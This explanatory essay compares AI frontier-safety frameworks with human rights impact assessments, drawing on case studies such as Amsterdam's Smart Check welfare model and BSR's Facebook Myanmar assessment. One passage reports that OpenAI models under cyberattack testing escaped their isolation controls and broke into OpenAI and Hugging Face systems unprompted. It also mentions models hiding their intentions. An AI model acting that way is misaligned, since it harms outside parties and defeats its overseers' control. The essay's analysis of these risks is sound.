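Rights advocates object that these frameworks concentrate on disasters that may never happen and overlook people AI is already harming. The thresholds support this objection. Suppose employers use a language model to rank job applications, and it wrongly rejects 200,000 disabled people a year. The model has not helped anyone build a weapon, attack a network or automate AI research, so it crosses none of the thresholds for those dangers. OpenAI's 2025 framework targets severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Losing the chance of a job does not count as a grave injury, no matter how many people are affected.

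Developers reply that the frameworks are only part of their safety work. Anthropic, for instance, deals with other concerns through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society, and wants to keep its framework focused on catastrophic risks. Specialisation is reasonable, just as an airline can have one team to prevent crashes and another to handle discrimination in ticket sales.

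A developer's other policies may be less binding than its safety framework. The developer has committed to a particular response before release if a model crosses a weapons threshold. If its researchers find that the model discriminates, they may have no comparable commitment to invoke, and the launch can go ahead while they write a report. The developer could correct this by deciding in advance which findings about rights would delay a release, such as a large, unexplained gap in error rates between groups.

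### Dangers that no intended use reveals

Safety researchers have the opposite complaint, that a rights assessment can miss dangers that come from the model itself because it usually starts with a use and the people it affects.

In 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced to see their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. An assessor working from Article 27 would have had nothing to examine, because the models had no deployer, no customers and no intended use affecting Hugging Face's staff. A thorough study by the developer could have considered what would happen if models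 escaped a test, but only with technical knowledge of how they behaved.

Consulting affected people would not have revealed the problem either. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Disabled nurses can explain how a hiring form excludes them, but they cannot tell from a conversation whether a model is hiding its intentions.

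Rare events are also difficult to estimate from experience. If a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no dangerous failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses would mean about 10,000 failures. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* warns that a provider could exploit this by collecting little data, observing no harm and reporting a probability of zero. Safety researchers therefore try to provoke failures and look for the abilities that would make them possible.

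### Whether the right to life covers catastrophe

Human rights lawyers can reply that they do not need a separate framework for catastrophe. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus would violate the right to life on an enormous scale, and ranking risks by severity first would put it at the top even if it were unlikely.

States have a duty under human rights law to protect people from dangerous activities, and cannot simply wait for an accident. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people living nearby. Experts had warned the authorities about the danger two years earlier, and the court held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. A government that ignored credible evidence that an AI model could help terrorists make a biological weapon might breach the same duty.

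Severity-first ranking can put risks in the wrong order because many methods have a top severity category that is too broad. In the Catalan authority's matrix, a death and a pandemic both have very high severity. Suppose a medical chatbot is certain to cause 5 deaths a year, while another model has a one in 100,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10 million people. Their severity is equal, so the ranking depends on likelihood, and the chatbot comes first. But the attack's expected death toll is 10 million ÷ 100,000 = 100 a year, 20 times the chatbot's. An assessor could avoid this by comparing scope (the number of people affected) within the top category, as the UN Guiding Principles imply.

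Ranking catastrophe first creates a different problem if every imaginable disaster counts. An assessor reviewing a museum's chatbot could spend all their time on invented chains of events that end in world war, and never get to visitors' privacy. Capability thresholds help the assessor decide which dangers are credible enough to include. If tests show that a model falls below the threshold for giving useful help with a weapon, the assessor can set that scenario aside and concentrate on others.

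Rights law also usually deals with people who exist. A disaster that killed everyone would violate the rights of billions of people, but many people who worry about extinction are also concerned about the future generations who would never live. The UN Human Rights Committee has mentioned future generations in its guidance on the right to life, though people who have not been born cannot bring claims themselves.

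The right to life gives companies and governments a reason to prevent catastrophe, but no method for finding out whether a model could cause one. A developer that relied only on a rights assessment would know that a pandemic is extremely severe without knowing whether its model makes one more likely.

### When a safety measure burdens rights

Preventing misuse often means watching people. When its AI-research threshold applies, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff as well as by AI systems. This interferes with employees' privacy, though it affects relatively few people, who can know about it in advance. Anthropic's safety roadmap also lists an internal report on how changing data retention could improve its safeguards. Keeping conversations longer could expose someone who spreads a dangerous project over several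 months, but it would also leave more private information for hackers to steal or governments to demand.

Reporting users to the police is a harder case. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might do so if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

Suppose a company's chatbot has 50 million users, 500 of whom are planning serious violence. Software scans every conversation and flags 400 of the 500, along with 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 50,000 innocent people. Employees then read the flagged conversations. They clear 48,500 of the innocent people and 100 of those planning violence, and report the remaining 1,800 people to the police. Only 300 of those reported, or one in six, are planning violence.

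A safety engineer starts with the 500 dangerous users. The police hear about 300 of them, so the engineer would investigate why the other 200 were not reported. More sensitive software might flag 450 of the dangerous users instead of 400, while raising the false alarm rate to 1%. It would then flag about 500,000 innocent people, or 9,000 more for each extra dangerous user. The engineer might reject this change because the reviewers could not handle the extra flags, but if the company hired more reviewers, the residual risk would fall. The engineer should also ask whether dangerous users would switch to a model they can run unmonitored on their own computers.

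A rights assessor lists everyone the measure affects. Potential victims have a right to life, which is the strongest reason for scanning. The software interferes with the privacy of all 50 million users, including those it never flags. About 50,000 innocent people have a stranger read what may be their most private thoughts, and 1,500 of them come to the attention of the police. Other users may stop asking for help with violent thoughts or an abusive partner because they fear a report. The software might also flag some languages or dialects more often, so the company needs to compare error rates between them.

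The company's terms of service are not a sufficient legal basis on their own. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities if they become aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It does not require them to search for such crimes, and lawyers can dispute whether a chatbot is a hosting service. Data protection law also applies.

A government that ordered the scanning would have to meet a high standard. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU Court of Justice allowed governments to require automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only when facing a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and with independent review. The content of conversations is more revealing than such data, and under the *Schrems* judgment, giving the police general access to that content could violate the essence of the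 right to privacy.

Preventing violence is a legitimate aim, and the scanning helps to some extent, so the assessment depends largely on whether a less intrusive measure would work. That varies with the threat. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the chatbot can refuse without involving the police. But if someone writes that they will attack a named school tomorrow, refusing to help does not protect the pupils. The company could therefore report only specific and imminent threats to the police.

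| What the company does | Dangerous users reported | Innocent people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses dangerous requests and reports nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Reports only specific and imminent threats | 180 | 60 |
| Reports everyone the reviewers do not clear | 300 | 1,500 |

The middle option spares 1,440 innocent people but misses 120 dangerous ones, so it is not equally effective, and the assessor has to weigh the difference. Severity-first ranking favours the potential victims, because death is irreversible. But the police can do little with a vague threat, and an armed raid on an innocent person can also end in a death. The company could send the vaguer cases to violent-threat specialists, who might contact the user or wait for more evidence, and involve the police only if the danger became specific. If the specialists found that many of the 120 went on to attack someone, the case for wider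 reporting would be much stronger.

Whether to send a report also depends on the country. Where the police torture dissidents or the courts execute people for homosexuality, a report could cause the kind of harm the measure is meant to prevent. The company should not send reports there unless it can be confident they will not lead to such abuses, even if the same reports would be justified elsewhere.

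If the company wrongly reports someone, that person should learn about it once this would no longer endanger anyone or damage an investigation, and should be able to have the record corrected. The company should delete conversations soon after reviewers clear them, and it should publish how many people it reports and how many reports prove unfounded. It would also need a new assessment before using the scanner to look for minor drug offences, because these don't involve the threat to life that justified reading the conversations.

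## Judging whether an assessment was done well

Regulators, journalists and board members usually see a rights assessment only after it is finished. They may have an afternoon to judge a document that took months to write, and they can rarely examine the system themselves. It helps them to know what assessors tend to leave out.

### What organisations overlook

FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is based on interviews with 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Of these, 11 worked for providers, 10 for deployers and 5 for organisations that both develop and use AI. The other 12 were experts, such as academics and staff of human rights bodies.

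None of the providers or deployers that FRA studied assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias. In four of the five fields, nobody mentioned the right most closely related to what the system did.

| Field | One of the systems discussed | Right that nobody mentioned |
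|---|---|---|
| Education | Software that assesses young children's reading | Education |
| Employment | Software that assesses job candidates | Choosing an occupation and engaging in work |
| Law enforcement | Software that looks for false reports to the police | Presumption of innocence and the right of defence |
| Public benefits | Software that helps to assess social insurance claims | Social security and social assistance |

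In the fifth field, asylum, a company developing software to recognise dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum. An expert disagreed, because officials will presume that an applicant is lying if the software fails to recognise the applicant's dialect.

Anyone who reads that an audit found no bias should also ask what the auditors compared. One deployer used software to estimate risks such as violence among prisoners, and told FRA that two audits had found no bias related to the variables it used. An expert said the same system seemed to give Roma prisoners higher risk scores. Both statements could be true if the auditors examined the variables and not the scores.

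The interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risk. In most cases FRA could not tell why an organisation had chosen a measure, how well it worked, or whether anyone had tested it. In experiments, reviewers have often failed to correct a biased system, so stating that a member of staff checks every result is not evidence of lower risk.

FRA does not present its small sample as representative, and it held the interviews before the AI Act's duties applied. It also had trouble finding people willing to be interviewed. Those who agreed may be more open about their work than those who refused, so ordinary practice could be worse than what FRA found.

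### The Dutch pilots

Dutch public bodies have had their own method since 2021, when Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the Interior Ministry. People from different professions work through a long list of questions about an algorithm and then discuss whether to use it. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilots held in 2023 with organisations that included municipalities, provinces and the tax authority.

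Participants generally liked the method, including those who had doubted its usefulness. They valued hearing how colleagues in other roles had made decisions, and some found problems that their organisation needed to fix.

The pilots also had weaknesses that a reader can look for in other assessments. Almost all the organisations examined an algorithm they had already developed or put into use, when stopping is most expensive. Some had not considered who would receive the completed document or what decision it would inform. The standard format allowed five hours of discussion. One of the two teams running the pilots, the government's own IT advisers, often wanted to look further into data quality or performance but had no time. The other team, from Utrecht University, regarded the sessions as a starting point and the deeper work as the organisation's job.

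Straatman and colleagues warn that organisations may treat FRAIA as a "checkbox" and give whatever answers they need. They also say that a favourable result does not mean an organisation should go ahead, and that the document is not enough for accountability. A journalist who obtains a completed FRAIA should therefore also ask for the test results behind it and the decision that followed.

All the participants were volunteers, so they were less likely to bring a very risky or controversial algorithm. Utrecht University was also evaluating its own method, and its staff usually had no access to the completed documents. The pilots are therefore good evidence of what participants thought of the process, but little evidence that it protected anyone's rights. Utrecht and the research firm Dialogic have since developed a new version of the method.

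### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much more than most of the organisations FRA interviewed. It built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find mistakes in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. When the model flagged an application, investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting and visit their home, but the application was not automatically rejected.

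Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the results. The investigative newsroom asked the city for its code and documents in January 2023, and the city complied immediately.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 pieces of information and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The 15 did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background, although the designers knew that some could act as proxies for them. The city trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

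| Stage | Whom the process wrongly flagged more often | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Women, and people with only Dutch nationality | |
| First model, tested on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 | People without Dutch citizenship (30% more often) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often) | More bias against vulnerable groups than caseworkers showed |
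| Adjusted model, tested again | Western and non-Western applicants almost equally | A wider gap between full-time parents and others |
| Live pilot, June to August 2023 | Women (22% more often than men), and Dutch nationals | More investigations, with hardly any improvement in how often they found a problem |

The early tests had no consequences for applicants. To adjust the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of Western applicants and less to those of non-Western applicants. It did the reverse for cases not worth investigating.

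The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients. The council opposed the project, but the city went ahead with the pilot. In late November 2023, after seeing the results, it announced that it would shelve Smart Check.

### One model and three measures of fairness

Amsterdam judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also calculated other measures. The table converts its percentages for the first model into numbers per 1,000 applicants.

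| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Did not need investigating | 530 | 403 |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged** | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, applicants without Dutch nationality were about 30% worse off. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those without Dutch nationality were 70% more likely to be flagged. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so by that measure the model seems biased against Dutch applicants.

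The city chose its measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, which is a reasonable aim. But if the model were equal on that measure, wrongly flagging 137 people per 1,000 in each group, it would still flag 26% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 34% of such applicants in the other group. These rates differ because a smaller share of the other group had done nothing wrong. When groups differ in this way, a model that makes mistakes cannot be equal on all three measures and also flag both groups at the same rate. An assessment should therefore explain its choice of measure and report the results on the other measures too.

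### How to interpret the end of Smart Check

One view is that Amsterdam's process worked. The city had written in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for its citizens. It then tested the model on live cases, did not like the results and stopped. Other authorities have done far less. Rotterdam, for example, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

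A harsher view is that the city spent heavily on following the recommended methods and still ended up with a system that was neither fair nor effective, as the journalists recount in a version of the story published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. If the city had listened to the Participation Council, which had already said no, it would have saved the money and would not have used real applicants to find out that the model did not work.

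Others may see a technical failure that the city could have fixed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was too low, so raising it would have reduced the number of investigations. A low cut-off would not explain why the bias changed direction, but chance might be part of the answer. Suppose the pilot covered 1,000 women and 1,000 men and wrongly flagged 122 of the women and 100 of the men, a difference of 22%. A gap at least that large would appear about 12% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men. Readers can't judge whether chance could explain a gap if an assessment gives percentages without the number of people behind them.

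Nobody knows whether applicants were better off without Smart Check. The caseworkers had their own bias against women, and the city could not compare them with the model on the same applications because the model completely replaced their first screening during the pilot. If the city had randomly sent half of the applications to caseworkers, it would have known whether the model was worse than the process it replaced.

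The adjusted model had looked fair on old applications, so the case is good evidence for testing a system on live ones and being prepared to drop it. It is much weaker evidence that no city could build a fair welfare model.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh to escape killings, rapes and arson by the security forces. Many people in Myanmar used the internet mainly through Facebook, which had carried a great deal of hatred against the Rohingya. In 2018, the company commissioned BSR to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, six years after civil society organisations began raising concerns with Facebook.

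BSR carried out its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) between May and September. BSR visited Myanmar twice, interviewed Facebook staff, and consulted about 60 people and organisations outside the company. Facebook paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control.

BSR rated the impacts on each group of rights for scope, scale, reversibility and likelihood. It put security first, because incitement on Facebook endangered lives, removing a post could not undo an attack, and the problem was very likely to continue. It considered the mistaken removal of posts less severe, since Facebook can usually restore them. Many of the people BSR consulted thought Facebook's rules were largely adequate but badly enforced, partly because Facebook lacked staff who understood Burmese and the local conflicts.

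Facebook published the report in November 2018. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, the report was unredacted. In the company's accompanying statement, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) conceded that Facebook had not done enough before that year to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. By the time of the statement, Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages and begun removing misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence. By August 2020 it had started giving data to UN investigators, and in March 2021 it adopted the company-wide human rights policy that BSR had recommended.

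Facebook also reported that between July and September 2018 it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar and found 63% of them itself, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. The increase shows that Facebook had become less dependent on other people's reports, but not how much hate speech it missed. Those 64,000 items would be 80% of the total if users had posted 80,000, but only 10% if they had posted 640,000.

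### What BSR did not assess

Critics mainly object that BSR focused on the future and said little about the harm Facebook had already been involved in. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) points out that the UN Guiding Principles require companies to "identify and assess" their impacts, while BSR set out to "identify and prioritize" them. In *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, BSR replies that others had already documented the problems and that it wanted to improve protection in the future.

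The choice matters because a company's part in the harm determines what it owes the victims. BSR concluded that Facebook did not cause or contribute to the security risks and was only "directly linked" to them through its users' actions. Opinio Juris is wrong to say that BSR ignored this category. Amnesty International makes the better point that the assessment did not openly address Facebook's part in what had already happened to the Rohingya. BSR's tables classify risks that might arise in future.

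Others have reached a different conclusion about the past. Amnesty quotes John Ruggie, who wrote the Guiding Principles, as saying in 2018 that a persistent refusal to make substantial changes "makes the attribution of 'contribution' inescapable". In 2022 Amnesty concluded that the company, by then called Meta, had substantially contributed to the violations. According to The Independent, Meta did not answer questions about that report but said the assessment it had commissioned was among the sources still guiding its work in Myanmar.

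Courts have not settled the matter. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, but the court has no jurisdiction over companies (Solomon, 2026, *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?*). In the United States, two women have sued over the destruction of their villages, which they blame partly on Facebook's algorithms. Meta opposed their request for a rehearing by the full appeal court, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. The dispute concerns Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what users post.

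BSR's report was useful for preventing further harm, and its ratings followed the Guiding Principles closely. But a board member who read only that report in 2018 could have concluded that Facebook needed better moderation without asking what it owed the people already harmed.

### Self-assessment and risk hacking

Most organisations assess their own systems, and a low rating saves them money. They can get one through risk hacking, which means choosing convenient definitions or methods without falsifying anything.

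Smart Check's figures show how much the choice of measure and grouping can change a result. The gap was 30% on one measure, 70% on another and in the opposite direction on a third. It was almost twofold for people with non-Western nationalities, but only 30% for everyone without Dutch citizenship. An assessor with three measures, four ways of grouping people and two time periods could make the same comparison in 24 ways and publish the most reassuring one. Amsterdam published unfavourable results, and there is no sign that it chose its measure to look good.

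An organisation can also divide up the people affected. A group of 20 hospitals could assess the nursing filter separately at each hospital and report each time that it affects only 50 disabled nurses, when it affects 1,000 in total.

A reader can check for risk hacking by asking when the team chose its method. If the team chose it after seeing the results, or changed the method it used for earlier systems, it should explain why. The reader can also ask for the rating under a less favourable but equally reasonable definition. If the rating changes from "low" to "high", the board should base its decision on the higher rating until someone shows it is wrong.

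Regulators could prevent much of this by prescribing the measures, but they might choose ones that suit some systems badly. Self-assessment is hard to replace because regulators would need inspectors for every system, and the deployer knows most about how its staff work. FRA proposes keeping self-assessment and having independent bodies with enough money and expertise check it. Some data protection authorities already lack the resources for their current duties.

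### Checklists and paid assessors

Checklists make it easy to complete an assessment without thinking, but they also help people who do not know where to begin. Several providers and deployers FRA interviewed asked for templates, and a list of rights would have reminded the education companies of the right to education. When an assessment is poor, the problem is usually the answers rather than the checklist. One way to test an answer is to replace the system's name with another product's. If "we use representative data and trained staff" would be just as true of a museum chatbot, the answer contains no information about the system under assessment.

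Critics also distrust assessors who depend on the company for their fee and perhaps for their next contract. BSR went on to assess Facebook's effects in Cambodia. An outside assessor at least has some distance from the product, and a company is more likely to give access to someone it has hired. Lighthouse Reports could use a public records request to examine Smart Check, but journalists have no such right to a private company's records.

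BSR had editorial control, which protects the wording of the findings but does not guarantee that the assessor investigates the most important question. BSR stated that its work was not an audit and that judging how completely or effectively Facebook carried out its policies was outside its scope. It also had to rely on information from the company. A reader should check who set the scope, what it excluded and which documents the assessor requested but did not receive. A regulator could weaken the assessor's financial tie to the company by choosing the assessor and billing the company for the work.

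### Secrecy

Organisations often have good reasons to withhold part of an assessment. BSR kept the names of the people it consulted in Myanmar confidential for their safety. It also warned that publishing detailed rules for moderators could show people who spread hatred how to get around the rules.

Such reasons justify removing a name or a technical detail, but they seldom justify withholding the whole analysis. After publishing the Myanmar report in full, Facebook released only executive summaries of its assessments for Cambodia, Indonesia and Sri Lanka, as BSR's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook In Cambodia* (2020) records. A summary can list recommendations, but it rarely gives outsiders enough information to dispute a rating.

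Amsterdam let outsiders test a model without giving them private records. Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own data and gave the journalists totals for each group. The journalists still had to trust the city to report the numbers correctly. When the city repeated some of its earlier analysis, a few results differed from the published ones by more than rounding could explain, though the overall findings were the same. An independent auditor with access to the records could have found out why.

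### Whether assessments change decisions

There is little evidence that assessments change what organisations do. A deployer in employment told FRA that measuring bias by gender and age had raised awareness but had led to no new process or policy. Facebook changed a great deal in 2018, but much of that work had begun before BSR finished its assessment, and the UN and the press were also pressing the company. In Amsterdam, the results of the live pilot seem to have mattered more than the earlier objections from welfare recipients' representatives.

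The AI Act will produce many more assessments, but regulators will probably see very few that ended in "no", because an organisation that abandons its plans has no system to notify the authority about. Researchers who counted only notified assessments would underestimate how often assessments stop a project.

Organisations could provide better evidence by recording the original plan and each later change, with its date and the finding that prompted it. Governments could get even stronger evidence when they can't support every agency that wants help with an assessment. They could choose the first group by lottery and, a year later, compare its systems with those of the agencies still waiting.

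### Tests for a finished assessment

Someone with only a few hours could start with these questions.

1. **Could the assessment have ended in "no"?** Look for the date on which the organisation bought or launched the system, a comparison with not using it, and the name of someone with the power to stop it. Amsterdam had a decision point after its pilot. BSR's task was to improve how Facebook managed its presence in Myanmar, where it already had about 20 million users.
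2. **Are there separate ratings for each right and each group?** Check first for the right closest to the system's purpose. Then check whether one rating covers very different harms. BSR gave a single set of security ratings to seven risks, ranging from incitement to violence to the misuse of stolen data.
3. **Does it cover harm that has already happened?** If the system is in use, the assessment should identify the people it has harmed, the organisation's part in that harm and what it will do for them.
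4. **Is there evidence that each mitigation works?** Ask for results from before and after, with the number of people in each group. Results from old data are a start, but Smart Check's adjustment passed that test and failed in use.
5. **Can an outsider check it?** Pick the most important number in the document and ask the organisation to show how it arrived at it. If it refuses, ask whether an independent auditor has seen the data and may publish the result.
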